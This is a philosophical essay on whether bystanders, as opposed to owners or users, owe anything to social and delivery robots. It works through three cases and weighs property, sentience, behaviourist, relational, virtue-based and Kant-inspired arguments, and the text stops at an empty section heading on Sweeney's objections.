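# What Bystanders and the Public Owe Social Robots

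## Who counts as a bystander and what might be owed

Social robots are machines with bodies that interact with people through social cues such as speech, gaze, gesture or displayed emotion. They work in hospitals, care homes, schools and shops, and simpler robots now carry groceries along the pavement. Most people who come across such a machine did not buy it, do not run it and want nothing from it. They may step around it, photograph it, help it over a kerb or kick it, or watch someone else do so. Few authors have asked directly whether these people have any moral responsibility toward the robot and, if so, whether it goes beyond leaving the robot alone.

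### Social robots and delivery robots

Researchers disagree about what makes something a robot. According to Nyholm et al. (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, their definitions usually describe an embodied machine with sensors that detect its surroundings and actuators that let it respond, in order to perform some task. A Roomba vacuum cleaner fits that description. A social robot is also designed to interact with people in interpersonal ways. One well-known example is Paro, which looks like a baby seal and responds to people in a way that some find soothing. NAO and Pepper have a simplified human form, and Pepper has taken part in funerals. A chatbot is not a social robot in this sense because it has no body.

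Delivery robots are a borderline case of social robots. *Inconsequential Encounters* (Dobrosovestnova, 2025), a doctoral thesis on the robots that Starship Technologies runs in Tallinn, classes them as functional machines. They have six wheels and no face, weigh about 35 kilograms and travel at up to 6 kilometres an hour. People in Tallinn nonetheless called them "cute", and Dobrosovestnova caught herself cheering them across the road. She and her collaborators also ran an online study comparing a Starship robot with three more conventionally social robots, with about a hundred ratings for each. Respondents credited the delivery robot with the least mental and emotional life of the four, but their ratings of how far a robot can be treated well or badly did not differ significantly. These ratings are impressions formed from videos and are not evidence of what the machines are. They are still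 a reason to keep delivery robots in the discussion, since people seem to have some of the same moral reactions to them as to more conventional social robots.

### Owners, operators, users and bystanders

A single delivery involves most of the relevant people. A company owns the robot, which drives itself most of the way, but a remote operator can take over when it gets into difficulty. The café worker who loads it and the customer who unlocks it with an app are both users. Everyone else on the pavement is there for reasons unrelated to the delivery.

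Researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) named bystanders early on but then paid them little attention. Jean Scholtz of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology listed five roles a person can have around a robot: supervisor, operator, mechanic, teammate and bystander. Scholtz (2002), *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems*, describes the bystander as someone who does not explicitly interact with the robot but shares its physical space, and therefore needs some idea of what it will do. She was concerned with coexistence and good design, and did not ask what the bystander might owe.

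Eighteen years later, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Sirkin, Abrams and colleagues (2020), in *The Forgotten in HRI*, proposed the term "incidentally copresent persons", or InCoPs, for people who find themselves in a robot's presence without seeking to interact with it. They argued that the field was used to studying users in laboratories and had overlooked this group. The call for papers for their workshop listed robot abuse, attempted theft and negotiations over right of way among the behaviour worth studying. Some later work, such as *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025), treats "bystander" and "InCoP" as the same thing.

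Dobrosovestnova finds the newer term helpful but thinks it makes people sound more passive than they are. Among people who encounter robots on the street, she distinguishes helpers, bullies and explorers. Explorers stand in front of a robot or nudge it to see how it will react. Her point matters for ethics because a word that suggests mere presence can obscure the choices people make.

A bystander is anyone who encounters a robot, or witnesses its treatment, without being its owner, operator or intended user. This includes a visitor to a home with a companion robot, and both a person who kicks a robot and a person who sees it happen. The term describes a relation to a particular robot at a particular time, so someone who has lunch delivered by one robot is a bystander to the next robot that passes her door.

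### Being wronged and having duties

A moral patient is a being that people can wrong, so they must take account of it for its own sake. A dog is the usual example. Someone who kicks a dog for fun wrongs the dog, even if it has no owner and nobody is looking. Being a moral patient means having moral status, which a dog has and a football lacks. A moral patient need not be able to answer for its own conduct, since people can wrong a newborn baby.

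The duty not to kick a dog is a direct duty, because people owe it to the dog. An indirect duty concerns one thing but is owed to someone else. If a man promises his neighbour that he will water her fern, his duty concerns the fern, but he owes it to the neighbour. People might owe indirect duties concerning a robot to its owner, to those who witness its treatment, or to themselves, if people can have duties to themselves. A person can therefore accept many duties concerning robots without believing that a robot is a moral patient. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether the duties people feel are direct or indirect.

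A negative duty is a duty to refrain from doing something, such as tripping a pedestrian, while a positive duty is a duty to act, such as by helping up a pedestrian who has fallen. Ethicists commonly treat positive duties as easier to override than negative ones. A commuter late for a train may perhaps walk past a stranger's spilled shopping, but being late does not entitle him to kick it aside.

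The two distinctions are independent. Suppose a woman tells a man to stop beating a robot because children are watching. If she had a duty to do so, it was a positive duty owed to the children. A teenager who decides not to shove a robot because it might feel the shove supposes that he has a negative duty to the robot.

Brščić and colleagues define robot abuse as persistent offensive action, or physical violence, that violates a robot's role or its human-like or animal-like nature. This definition does not require suffering, so one can call an act robot abuse while believing that the robot felt nothing. Intervention is anything a bystander does to stop, soften or repair such mistreatment, from setting a toppled robot upright to confronting the person who toppled it.

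### Three cases

In case A, a stranger kicks a company's delivery robot as it drives past, and another pedestrian sees it happen. Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* describes a similar incident in Brisbane, where a young woman on a night out kicked a dog-shaped robot called Stampy hard in the head. In 2015, strangers destroyed the hitchhiking robot hitchBOT.

In case B, a man beats his own companion robot in a public park, in front of children. He damages no one else's property and threatens nobody.

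In case C, a robot is stuck in snow. Nobody put it there or mistreated it, so freeing it would be help, not intervention in the sense just given. The case is based on real events. In Tallinn in December 2021, Dobrosovestnova met a woman who was clearing snow from a robot's path with her foot. People who discussed such scenes online disagreed. One thought helping was a moral duty and was angry at somebody who had filmed a struggling robot instead. Another wrote, "Don't give free labor to the company that owns the robots".

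### What ownership explains

The simplest account of the wrong in case A is that the robot belongs to someone. The company has to inspect it and perhaps pay for repairs, and a customer may go without dinner. This account requires no theory of what goes on inside robots. It implies that the company can complain and that compensation would put things right. It also implies that the kick would be harmless if the company had hired the stranger to test the robot's balance, since the company could then hardly object. The other pedestrian has a modest reason to act, the same reason she would have to call out or make a report if she saw him kicking a parked bicycle.

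The comparison with the bicycle also shows a limit of the ownership account. Ownership, as Monash Lens points out, does not distinguish damage to robots from damage to cars or bicycles, and many people have the intuition that "violence" toward a robot is wrong in some further way. If they are right, property is only part of what is at stake in case A; otherwise, we still need to explain why they are mistaken.

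In case B, ownership explains nothing, because the man owns the robot. Monash Lens likewise argues that other people's property rights cannot account for our unease when someone abuses his own robot. Property rights also count against intervening, though the article does not go this far. An owner is ordinarily free to break what he owns, and everyone else is expected to leave it alone, so a witness who pulled the robot away from him would be the one interfering with property. Anyone who thinks the witness may do so, or should at least say something, needs a reason other than property.

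The children might supply a reason against the beating, since they may be frightened or upset, and upsetting others does count against an act. Monash Lens gives this little weight, arguing that some people will be upset by almost anything, including things that are clearly right to do. A more ambitious reason is spillover, the supposed effect of how people treat robots on how they treat humans and animals. On that view, the problem is what the children might learn or what the man is practising. Both reasons are about people, so a useful test is to ask whether anything would still be wrong if the man beat the robot in an empty park.

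A sceptic can reply that nothing is wrong in the empty park, and that case B makes people uneasy because the robot looks as if it is suffering, although it is not. This may be correct, but it depends on a claim about the moral status of robots and a view of how far to trust such feelings. Facts about ownership cannot establish either, so respect for other people's property is not enough to settle what bystanders owe.

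The company's ownership of the robot does not settle whether bystanders owe help in case C. Freeing the robot helps the company, but sending machines out in winter does not entitle a business to the labour of everyone who walks by. Ownership can also make people hesitate. Dobrosovestnova reports that some people in Tallinn who were willing to help held back because they did not know whether they were allowed to touch the robot.

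### One witness and the public together

A witness in case A has a few seconds to decide what to do. She may not know whose robot it is or whether it is damaged, and she has reason to consider her own safety, since the man who kicked it may become hostile if she intervenes. She can call out, pick the robot up, contact the company or walk on. The public acts more slowly but has more power. It can use custom, schooling and law to settle what counts as decent behaviour around robots and whether they should be on the pavement at all.

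Dobrosovestnova makes a related distinction between street life, where people meet the robot, and public discourse, where citizens, journalists, companies and policymakers argue about it. *Beyond the User* (Dobrosovestnova, Babel and Pelikan, 2025) applies the same distinction to service robots more generally. The two affect each other. News stories about people freeing robots reassured hesitant passers-by in Tallinn that helping was acceptable. Estonia amended its traffic law to accommodate the robots, while Toronto banned them.

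An individual duty does not follow from a collective one, or the other way round. A city could reasonably require delivery companies to rescue their own robots from the snow, and its residents could then walk past without doing anything wrong. In case B, an adult in the park might have good reason to speak to the man even if it would be a mistake to outlaw beating one's own robot. The spillover onto children, if it exists, would build up over many incidents, so it is a more natural concern for schools and legislators than for someone who witnesses a single incident.

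The public also has its own interests to protect. MassRobotics' *Public-Facing Robots in Shared Spaces*, a summary of a September 2025 workshop in Boston, notes that most existing regulations treat robots as products, vehicles or pilots, and that these categories don't account for robots operating among people who never consented to them. MassRobotics raises this as a governance problem, but it also bears on duty, because it is harder to argue that people must look after a machine when nobody asked whether they wanted it there.

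Opinions differ widely on what robots are owed. *Should Robots Have Standing?* (Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh, 2022) describes the traditional view that robots are tools, which leaves people with only the duties they have concerning any tool. Capacity-based accounts base a being's moral status on its own properties, above all the capacity to feel, while relational accounts base it on how people encounter and relate to the being. Nyholm et al. add that a robot might matter because it imitates or represents morally relevant properties it lacks. Other writers set aside the robot's status and consider how abuse affects people or what attitudes it expresses. Some lawyers would grant robots legal standing for practical purposes while leaving the moral question open. Few of these writers discuss bystanders, so we mostly have to infer a stranger's duties from what they say about robots in general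 or about the people who own and use them.

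## Arguments that a stranger can wrong the robot itself

Anyone who claims that a stranger wrongs a delivery robot by kicking it has to show both that the robot is a moral patient and that the stranger is among those who owe it moral consideration. Anyone can wrong a dog or a baby, but it is less clear who can wrong a robot, since several of the best-known arguments start from the bond between a robot and the people who live or work with it.

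Harris (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, identified 294 relevant items and found that scholars broadly agreed on one point: certain artificial entities may one day deserve moral consideration, and perhaps deserve it now. But some writers were concerned for the entities themselves and others for human society, so the agreement does not extend to the claim that people can wrong a robot.

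### If robots could feel

The capacity-based argument is short:

1. Any being that can feel is a moral patient.
2. Some robots can feel.
3. Therefore some robots are moral patients, and people can wrong them.

If the premises are true, the conclusion also applies to strangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal whose suffering people have some reason to avoid for the animal's own sake, whatever the consequences for other beings. That reason applies no matter who causes the suffering. If a kick hurt a delivery robot, the pain would be a reason not to kick it, whether the kicker was a company engineer or a tourist. The man in case B, who beats his own companion robot, could not justify the beating by saying he had paid for the robot, and beating it would be no better in an empty park than in a full one. Strangers would still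 owe a robot less than its owner does, just as a dog's owner has to feed it while a passer-by mainly has to avoid hurting it.

Philosophers disagree about whether feeling, consciousness, autonomy or some other capacity makes something a moral patient, and they do not always define these terms the same way. In *Thinking unwise*, Barrow (2022) compares two definitions of autonomy. On one, a system must be able to change its state without directly responding to an interaction. The other also requires it to perceive its environment and learn from experience. Many machines might meet such definitions without feeling anything, which is a reason to doubt that autonomy defined this way could make anything a moral patient.

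Few people have defended the claim that some robots can feel. Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019) write in *Sympathy for Dolores* that science gives no reason to think even the most complex service robots are minimally sentient, and that these robots show no self-awareness, motivations or preferences. Elder (2020) says in *How could you even ask that?* that robot ethicists rarely argue that today's robots are conscious. We can also explain why a robot acts as if it feels without supposing that it does. If a robot whimpers when someone drops it, an engineer probably added the whimper so that people would respond.

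These considerations fall short of proof. Cappuccio and colleagues concede that nobody has the tools to tell when a robot would meet the requirements. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, ask how anyone knows that a particular AI lacks sentience. AI has also changed a great deal since 2019 and 2020. According to Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, the philosopher Jeff Sebo argues in *The Moral Circle* (2025) that AI could have moral status because it is sentient, or even because it is likely enough to be. This argument needs only the weaker claim that some machines may well feel, which raises the separate problem of how to act under uncertainty.

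Even if the software controlling a robot were sentient, a kick would hurt it only if it registered the kick as unpleasant. It might register only a change in the angle of the wheels. The capacity-based account therefore gives strangers a clear duty to a robot only if the robot can experience their treatment as unpleasant, and as far as anyone can tell, present robots cannot.

### If robots behave as though they feel

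The philosopher John Danaher defends a view called ethical behaviourism, which avoids the question of what happens inside the machine. As Barrow explains it, a robot need not have any particular inner property as long as it behaves like something that does. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a robot's behaviour is equivalent to that of a recognised moral patient, people have sufficient ground for treating the robot as a moral patient too.
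2. Some robots behave in this way, or could do so.
3. Therefore people have sufficient ground for treating those robots as moral patients.

This argument is attractive because people never observe each other's pain directly. When they see a neighbour wince and snatch her hand from the stove, that is enough to convince them she is in pain. If such behaviour is enough for a neighbour or a dog, it can seem arbitrary to require more from a robot.

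Ethical behaviourism has no special difficulty with strangers, since nobody needs to own or know a robot for its behaviour to count, but short meetings are a problem. A single yelp does not make a robot equivalent to a dog, because a hurt dog also favours the injured leg and avoids the person who hurt it. A passer-by who sees a robot for ten seconds cannot tell how much of this it would do. If the robot's status depends on everything it can do, she might wrong it without having had any chance to know, and we would probably excuse her.

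The standard will also exclude many robots that people meet on pavements. The delivery robots in Tallinn do not behave much like dogs, so on this view the man in case A probably does not wrong the delivery robot. The companion robot in case B might come closer to meeting the standard, depending on what it can do besides cry out.

The main objection is that behaviour is good evidence of feeling only when feeling is the best explanation of it. It usually is with animals, but a social robot's designer may have copied the behaviour because people respond to it. Very little copying is needed. Elder cites research in which even technically informed users attributed agency and moral significance to simple robots because they had stylised faces and seemed to move on their own. Accepting such cues is risky, because manufacturers and hackers can exploit them, and the people responsible for a robot's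 behaviour can shift the blame onto the machine.

A behaviourist can fairly answer that simple tricks, such as a drawn-on face, do not count against the view because they are nowhere near behavioural equivalence. But this answer does not deal with a manufacturer who copies the whole range of a dog's behaviour. Even if the copy were perfect, knowing why the robot behaved as it did would weaken the inference that it has feelings. The behaviourist then has to say that the origin of behaviour is irrelevant, which is hard to accept if behaviour matters as evidence of feeling.

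### The relational account

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reject the usual way of deciding moral status, which they call the "properties approach". Someone picks a property that is sufficient for moral status, then checks whether an entity has it to decide whether the entity has moral status. In their view, nobody can say with confidence which property to pick or whether a given entity really has it. They also think this approach reverses the order in which people actually form moral relationships, because people first meet others and respond to them, and only afterwards find properties that seem to justify the response.

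Their positive argument can be put like this:

1. People know entities only as they appear within social life, never as they are in themselves.
2. Moral status must therefore depend on how an entity stands in relation to people, and not on hidden properties.
3. Some robots stand in relation to people as others who call for a response.
4. Therefore some robots can have moral status, whatever is or is not going on inside them.

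David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh reach the relational view by different routes. Gunkel draws on Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics begins when one person faces another, and extends the idea to animals and machines. Coeckelbergh, who published a relational account of moral consideration for robots in 2010, focuses more on how social relations, language and technology shape the way an entity appears before anyone judges it. On his view, calling a robot "just a machine" helps construct its status as well as describing it. The relational account may support rights for robots, but it also allows for weaker obligations that arise within particular relations.

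Part of the relational account's appeal is political. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh point out that powerful groups have used tests of rationality or consciousness to justify abusing beings who supposedly failed them. This worry has some historical support, but those abuses also involved false beliefs about the victims, so a defender of the capacity-based account can condemn them on that ground.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, writing in a collection Gunkel co-edited, objects that the relational account is a "camouflaged" version of the properties approach, because how people relate to something depends on its properties. They stroke Paro because it is soft and looks like a baby seal, and they would not stroke a filing cabinet with the same software. Sven Nyholm's objection is milder. He grants that people do not usually list another being's properties before deciding how to treat it, but he thinks properties,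 especially mental ones, help determine which treatment is appropriate.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never proposed to do without properties. In their view, properties matter as they appear to us in a social setting. They argue in return that the properties approach may itself be relationalism in disguise, because people project morally important properties onto beings they have already decided to treat as important.

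This reply answers Sætra's point that properties influence relations, but it is weaker against Nyholm. If someone ran into a burning house to save a crying baby and found a doll with a speaker in it, he would think he had been wrong about what was in the house, not that he had owed the doll a rescue until he got a better look at it. Elder reports a similar criticism, that relational accounts pay too little attention to whether our beliefs about the things we relate to are true.

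Sætra's objection also implies, perhaps unintentionally, that a stranger has the same obligations to a robot as a friend does, because if the robot's properties are what really matter, they are the same for everyone who walks past. The relational account would then cover strangers, but it would no longer be distinct from an account based on properties.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects to giving robots any moral consideration. In "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010), as Barrow summarises it, she argues that people make and own robots as tools, and that using them purely as means does no harm so long as nobody ascribes morally ambiguous properties to them. On her view, people also cannot dehumanise robots, because robots were never human. If she is right, a passer-by owes the robot itself nothing and should resist feeling otherwise.

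Gunkel answers that this is unrealistic, because people who work with robots form attachments to them. One group of soldiers gave their robot, Boomer, two medals and a funeral. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk find such examples unconvincing, since people can fall in love with a car or an espresso machine without giving it any claim to rights. They think we treat such objects well out of respect for the human work that went into them. Barrow doubts that this explains how the soldiers treated Boomer, since they would not have given another robot of the same model the same funeral.

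Barrow is probably right about why the soldiers held the funeral, but Bryson can accept everything in the story. It shows only that her advice is hard to follow, just as many people find it hard not to fear harmless spiders. She could add, without assuming anything about the robot, that a stranger who disrupted the funeral would have wronged the soldiers.

### Brief meetings with the owner absent

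Most of this debate concerns robots that people know well. Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller (2019), in *Applying a Social-Relational Model to Explore the Curious Case of hitchBOT*, instead apply relational models of moral standing to short encounters between a robot and a stranger, with no owner or operator present. Their analysis runs from non-social robots to fully social ones. The core of their argument can be reconstructed in four steps:

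1. A robot's moral standing with a person depends on the social relationship between them.
2. The robot's interface influences that relationship.
3. Developers are responsible for the interface.
4. Therefore developers share responsibility for the robot's moral standing with each person it meets.

If standing depends on the robot's relationship with each person, it can have more standing with some people than with others. Suppose a talking robot sits by a road and asks for a lift. One driver stops, chats with it for an hour and introduces it to her children. Another slows down to take a photograph, and a third mistakes it for rubbish. On this account, the robot has a good deal of standing with the first driver, a little with the second and perhaps none with the third. It has no standing apart from these relationships, so there is no further fact about how much it really has. For the same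 reason, a machine that makes no attempt to interact socially will generally have less standing with passers-by than one that greets them.

The owner's absence helps explain why Grodzinsky and colleagues turn to developers. A friend showing a visitor her companion robot can explain what it does and how she likes people to treat it. A stranger who meets a robot on a road has only its looks, words and movements to go on, and the developers chose these. Developers therefore "cannot wash their hands of responsibility", and have to consider how the interface will affect the robot's relationships with the people it meets. Grodzinsky and colleagues add that developers are responsible for how social robots affect the quality of relationships between humans.

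This conclusion is about developers, so its implications for strangers are a matter of inference, and they are awkward. Suppose that in case A the witness has greeted the delivery robot every morning for a year, while the man who kicks it has never given it a thought. She would wrong the robot if she kicked it, but he would not, because he has no significant relationship with it. She therefore could not truthfully tell him that he had wronged the robot. More generally, the people most inclined to attack robots would tend to have the least duty to leave them alone.

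Developers might reduce the problem by building robots that nearly everyone warms to at once. But then a company could give passers-by new obligations by making its product more appealing. In case C, where the robot is stuck in snow, a firm that wanted free rescues could give it a trembling voice and sad eyes. It would be strange if pedestrians then morally owed the robot more, when the firm had only found an effective way to ask for labour. The care that Grodzinsky and colleagues ask of developers might mean making some robots less endearing.

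### Whether a relation can bind an outsider

Barrow asks how a relationist could condemn someone who mistreats a family's robot but has no relation to the robot or the family. His example is Jibo, which its makers marketed as the first family robot, something between a thing and a family member. The family's life with Jibo gives them a reason to treat it well, but the outsider does not seem to have that reason.

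Drawing on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barrow holds that a true account of moral status should give every moral agent a reason to protect the being in question. The relational account gives reasons only to particular people. For example, a girl's father has a reason to attend her school play that other adults lack, but everyone has a reason not to push her off the stage, because she is a person who would be hurt. The relational account gives some people something like the father's reason to protect a robot, but it is unclear what could give everyone else a reason to protect it.

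Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could reply that the encounter is itself the relation, so every bystander has one. They write that before we know what something is, "we have already been called upon and obligated to make a decisive response". But people also encounter lamp posts, so an encounter alone can't be enough to create an obligation. Barrow quotes Gunkel as saying that "anything might take on a face", so we need to know when something has done so. If a thing has a face only when somebody responds to it as an other, then a person who kicks a robot with indifference again has no obligation to it. Even if he must respond in some way, it does not follow that he must respond kindly.

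Coeckelbergh gives a better reply in his later work. He argues that people establish moral status partly through what they say and do together, and that this status then becomes a social fact which individuals cannot change at will. A tourist who feels nothing at a war memorial still behaves badly if he climbs on it for a photograph. A community might likewise come to treat certain robots as beings that nobody should abuse, and that norm could bind a newcomer who had no feelings about them.

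This version can apply to strangers, but only where the practice exists. In Tallinn, people disagreed about whether helping a stuck robot was a duty or a gift to its owner, so a duty to help was far from a settled social fact there. Barrow also objects that when two people's relations to the same entity conflict, the relationist cannot say whose response is correct. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh prefer to call their position ethical pluralism, meaning that a community can share norms while interpreting them differently. Barrow answers that pluralists ordinarily start from several basic values, whereas relationists refuse to fix any in advance. Coeckelbergh's social facts do limit which responses are acceptable within a community, but they give little help to someone who thinks the whole community is wrong. The memorial example also leaves it unclear who is wronged, since the tourist's behaviour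 may be an offence against the dead and their families rather than against the stone.

Another possibility is that outsiders should respect relationships they are not part of. Elder observes that artworks, objects of sentimental attachment and the religious artefacts of other faiths can all matter morally, although they are clearly not persons. Someone who smashes Jibo shows contempt for something a family cherishes. This explains very well why a stranger should leave the robot alone. But he owes that duty to the family, so the explanation does not show that he wrongs Jibo.

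### Jecker on valued relationships

The bioethicist Nancy Jecker argues that people can wrong robots, without claiming that robots are conscious. Her 2021 paper *Can we wrong a robot?* distinguishes three bases for moral standing: a being's intrinsic properties, human responses to it, and the values found in relationships. She builds her argument on the third. Relationships with social robots can be highly valuable, and a robot's contribution to such a relationship may justify treating it with respect. On this view, someone who denies the robot that respect wrongs it.

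Showing that a robot contributes to something valuable is not enough to show that a stranger can wrong it. A piano may contribute a great deal to the friendship of two people who play duets on it, and both would lose something if a vandal destroyed it, but few people would think the vandal had wronged the piano. Jecker could reply that a companion robot is a party to a relationship, while the piano only supports one. Elder would dispute that a robot can be a party to a real relationship, which on Elder's view requires a person to be receptive to how the other sees things and what the other cares about. This is hard with a robot that has no outlook and cares about nothing.

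Jecker asks about robots in close relationships with us, and most of her examples are robots of that kind. The University of Washington's *Social robots deserve our appreciation, bioethicist says*, a press release about her article, mentions robots that read to older people in care homes and an owner who kicks a robotic pet down the stairs. We can infer that a visitor to a care home should be gentle with a resident's robot, though the obvious reason, as with Jibo, is concern for the resident.

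Her comparisons with other traditions may apply better to strangers. She refers to Shinto, in which spirits or gods inhabit all things, including objects that Westerners consider inanimate, and to the reverence of Nepal's Sherpa people for the Himalayas. A hiker can revere a mountain on first seeing it, without owning it. If robots merited a similar attitude, any passer-by could adopt it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh make a related point about environmental ethicists, who had to explain why rivers and forests matter even though they do not appear to think or feel.

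The comparison either applies to far more than social robots or barely applies to them. If spirits inhabit everything, they inhabit paving stones too, and nothing singles out social robots. Yet Jecker accepts that home vacuums and assembly-line robots are simple instruments. If mountains merit reverence because they are ancient and majestic, that reason hardly applies to a grocery robot. Her remark in the press release that people in Japan consider robots valuable for their own sake also generalizes about a whole country, and it would need evidence of how people there treat robots.

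### Virtue and recognition

Cappuccio and colleagues reject rights for robots but argue that social robots should count as moral patients. They concede that robots have no dignity of their own, and that people would not put the preservation of a robot before the rights of a human being. Their argument combines virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses and forms, with recognition theory, which studies how people acknowledge one another as persons and come to understand themselves through that acknowledgement. It can be set out as follows:

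1. A compassionate person does not behave cruelly toward something she responds to as a social other.
2. Social robots draw this response from people by appearing to recognise them.
3. Therefore a compassionate person does not behave cruelly toward social robots.
4. What a compassionate person would not do, others should not do either.

Coeckelbergh had asked virtue ethicists why virtue should require consideration for robots but not for every other sophisticated tool. Cappuccio and colleagues answer by appealing to recognition. They argue that a car, however powerful, does not seem to acknowledge its driver, while a social robot turns toward a person, reacts to her mood and seems to see her as someone in particular. They call such a robot a "pseudo-person".

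One objection is that the robot only simulates recognition. They agree, but the human half of the exchange is real, and they think this is enough to exercise a person's virtues and vices. Another objection is that a sensible person can tell a machine from a human being and adjust her conduct. They answer that habits and automatic reactions shape character more than explicit beliefs do, so knowing that the robot is a machine does not make the interaction morally neutral. How much of this happens in practice is an empirical question, and they acknowledge that long-term studies are lacking.

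They use the term "moral patient" but do not show that anyone can wrong a robot. They say that obligations involving robots are not necessarily obligations toward them, and that virtue ethicists need not claim that mistreatment is bad for the robot. The fault lies in the person who mistreats the robot. Their proposal therefore belongs with the character arguments, even though it begins from the robot's social behaviour.

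Cappuccio and colleagues' account also fits users better than strangers. They worry most that someone who gives orders to an obedient robot every day will come to enjoy the role of master and feel entitled to it. A pedestrian who meets a robot once has no time to form such a habit. They can still criticise him for abusing it, because they hold that abuse is blameworthy first of all for the defect it reveals, and a single vicious kick may reveal one. They also worry that others will imitate the abuser, so their argument also concerns people who see the kick. How much a robot seems to recognise people would presumably matter too. A hospital robot that greets visitors by name invites a more social response than a cool box on wheels, although Cappuccio and colleagues warn that people can anthropomorphise almost anything.

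### Confucian and ubuntu proposals

Elder thinks that both the capacity-based and the relational accounts leave out part of ordinary moral reasoning. People who look only at inner states overlook that even someone acknowledged as a person matters differently to a friend, a relative and a stranger, while those who look only at outward appearance treat relationships as a matter of how others make us feel. Elder proposes combining the two approaches by drawing on virtue ethics, especially the Confucian tradition, which pays close attention to what people in different relationships owe each other.

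Elder suggests that it can be wrong to make a robot that seems like a person prove that it deserves consideration, but that trusting appearances completely leaves people open to manipulation. The paper's title comes from an imagined quarrel in which one person questions another's standing and hears, "How could you even ask that?" The retort can be fair, because no friendship could survive constant demands for proof, but it can also be a way to evade a well-founded suspicion.

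A graded view of this kind suits strangers in one respect, since it leads us to expect that they owe less than friends do. But among humans, such differences rest on a basic respect that we owe everyone, and a theory of roles cannot establish by itself whether a robot is entitled to even that minimum. Elder adds a concern with how people try to find out. That concern applies to the people Dobrosovestnova calls explorers, who test how robots react. Briefly blocking a robot's path seems a reasonable way to satisfy one's curiosity, but hitting it to find out whether it feels pain does not, because if it does feel pain, the test itself wrongs it. This is an inference from Elder's view, not a rule that Elder gives for pedestrians.

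Ubuntu, a tradition of southern African thought, is often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Nyholm et al. mention research on ubuntu and social robots as an example of the intercultural work they want the field to do. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh report that Coeckelbergh has explored what it would mean to create a robot embedded in an ubuntu culture.

Such a view can cover bystanders because it starts from the community rather than from one person's attachment to one machine. A man who had never met a hospital's robot would still belong to the community in which patients and nurses dealt with it every day, so not knowing the robot would not excuse him for knocking it over for fun. The same reasoning could count against a robot. If what matters is that people become persons through one another, a machine that replaced human company might have a weak claim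 to protection, or none. A robot would also first need a place in communal life, which it does not gain just because a company operates it on public streets.

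## Arguments from harm to people and character

Immanuel Kant thought that a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work acts badly but does not wrong the dog. As Flattery explains in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, Kant held that people owe direct duties only to rationally autonomous beings. He accepted that dogs feel but denied that they are rationally autonomous. He thought the man acted badly because the shooting damages the man's own humanity, and "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

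Most people today would say the man wrongs the dog. But Kant's reason for condemning him does not depend on the dog's moral status, so it might also apply to a robot that feels nothing. If so, people could have indirect duties concerning a robot even if, as Bryson holds, they owe the robot itself nothing.

Kant predicts that people who are cruel to animals will become crueller to each other, which may or may not be true. He also claims that people have a duty to themselves not to dull their own sympathy. Someone who is cruel to an animal could fail in that duty even if he died the next day without having treated any person badly.

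### From dogs to robots

Kate Darling, a robotics researcher, argues that Kant's reasoning about animals extends to robotic companions. If treating animals inhumanely makes people inhumane, she argues, treating robots that way may do so too. Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, reports that Darling supports this by citing many US states' abuse-reporting laws, which recognise that animal abuse and child abuse often occur together.

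Flattery describes a workshop in which Darling had groups spend about 45 minutes with Pleos, robots that look like baby dinosaurs. After a break, she told each group to punish its Pleo, and everyone resisted to some degree. When she told them to destroy the Pleos, they all refused, although they believed the robots could not feel. This was not a controlled experiment, and some of them may have been unwilling just to smash an appealing toy in front of other people. The workshop also could not show how destroying a Pleo would have affected the person who did it, which is the subject of Darling's argument.

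David Levy, who has also argued for robot rights, thinks that children who see their parents scream at a robot or hit it may come to accept the same behaviour toward people. This differs from desensitisation, in which the abuser's own reluctance to cause pain wears away. A mother who shouts at her robot every evening could set her son a bad example while remaining gentle with people herself. Setting an example also requires an audience, so Levy's argument covers the man in case B, who beats his own companion robot in front of children, but would not cover him if he beat it in an empty park. Desensitisation could affect him whether or not anyone was watching.

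### Flattery's version of the argument

Flattery states the Kant-inspired argument as follows:

1. If people regularly treat sentient-like robots badly, they become more likely to treat humans badly.
2. People ought to avoid doing things that would make them more likely to treat humans badly.
3. Therefore people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

Sentient-like robots look and behave like beings that can feel. Flattery assumes that only beings that can feel have moral status and that robots cannot feel. He uses "rights" to mean any protections a community gives through its laws or firm social norms, so a robot could have rights in his sense without deserving them.

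Levy himself rejects the comparison with animals, because animals suffer and robots do not. Flattery replies that Kant condemned cruelty to animals because of how people respond to signs of suffering, not because of the suffering itself, and a lifelike robot can display similar signs. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh have each complained that rights of this kind serve only human interests. Flattery answers that the complaint is fair only if the robot has some claim of its own, and the argument assumes that it has none. Both replies seem right, but neither gives a reason to believe the argument's first premise.

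Unlike an appeal to property, the argument applies to people who mistreat their own robots. It applies less well to strangers, because its first premise is about regularly treating robots badly. The man in case A kicks a delivery robot once, which is hardly enough to form a habit, and the robot, a cool box on wheels, shows few signs of suffering for him to ignore. An owner who beats a whimpering robot every night fits Flattery's argument much better.

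Flattery also considers the objection that the argument would ban too much. Drinking and stressful work such as policing can also make people treat each other worse, but banning them for that reason would go too far. He replies that only the most lifelike robots raise serious concern, and admits that it is hard to decide how much morality the law should enforce.

He then points out that if lifelike robots endanger people by tempting them into bad habits, manufacturers could make fewer such robots. Anyone who accepts the argument should prefer this by default, since it removes the risk instead of managing it. He calls the resulting rule "Minimize Sentient Appearance": other things being equal, designers should make robots look and act as little like feeling beings as possible. A transparent panel showing the circuits would not be enough, because people can know that a robot is a machine and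 still react to its cries. If Flattery is right, manufacturers and their regulators have a responsibility that comes before any duty of passers-by.

### Sweeney's objections to spillover

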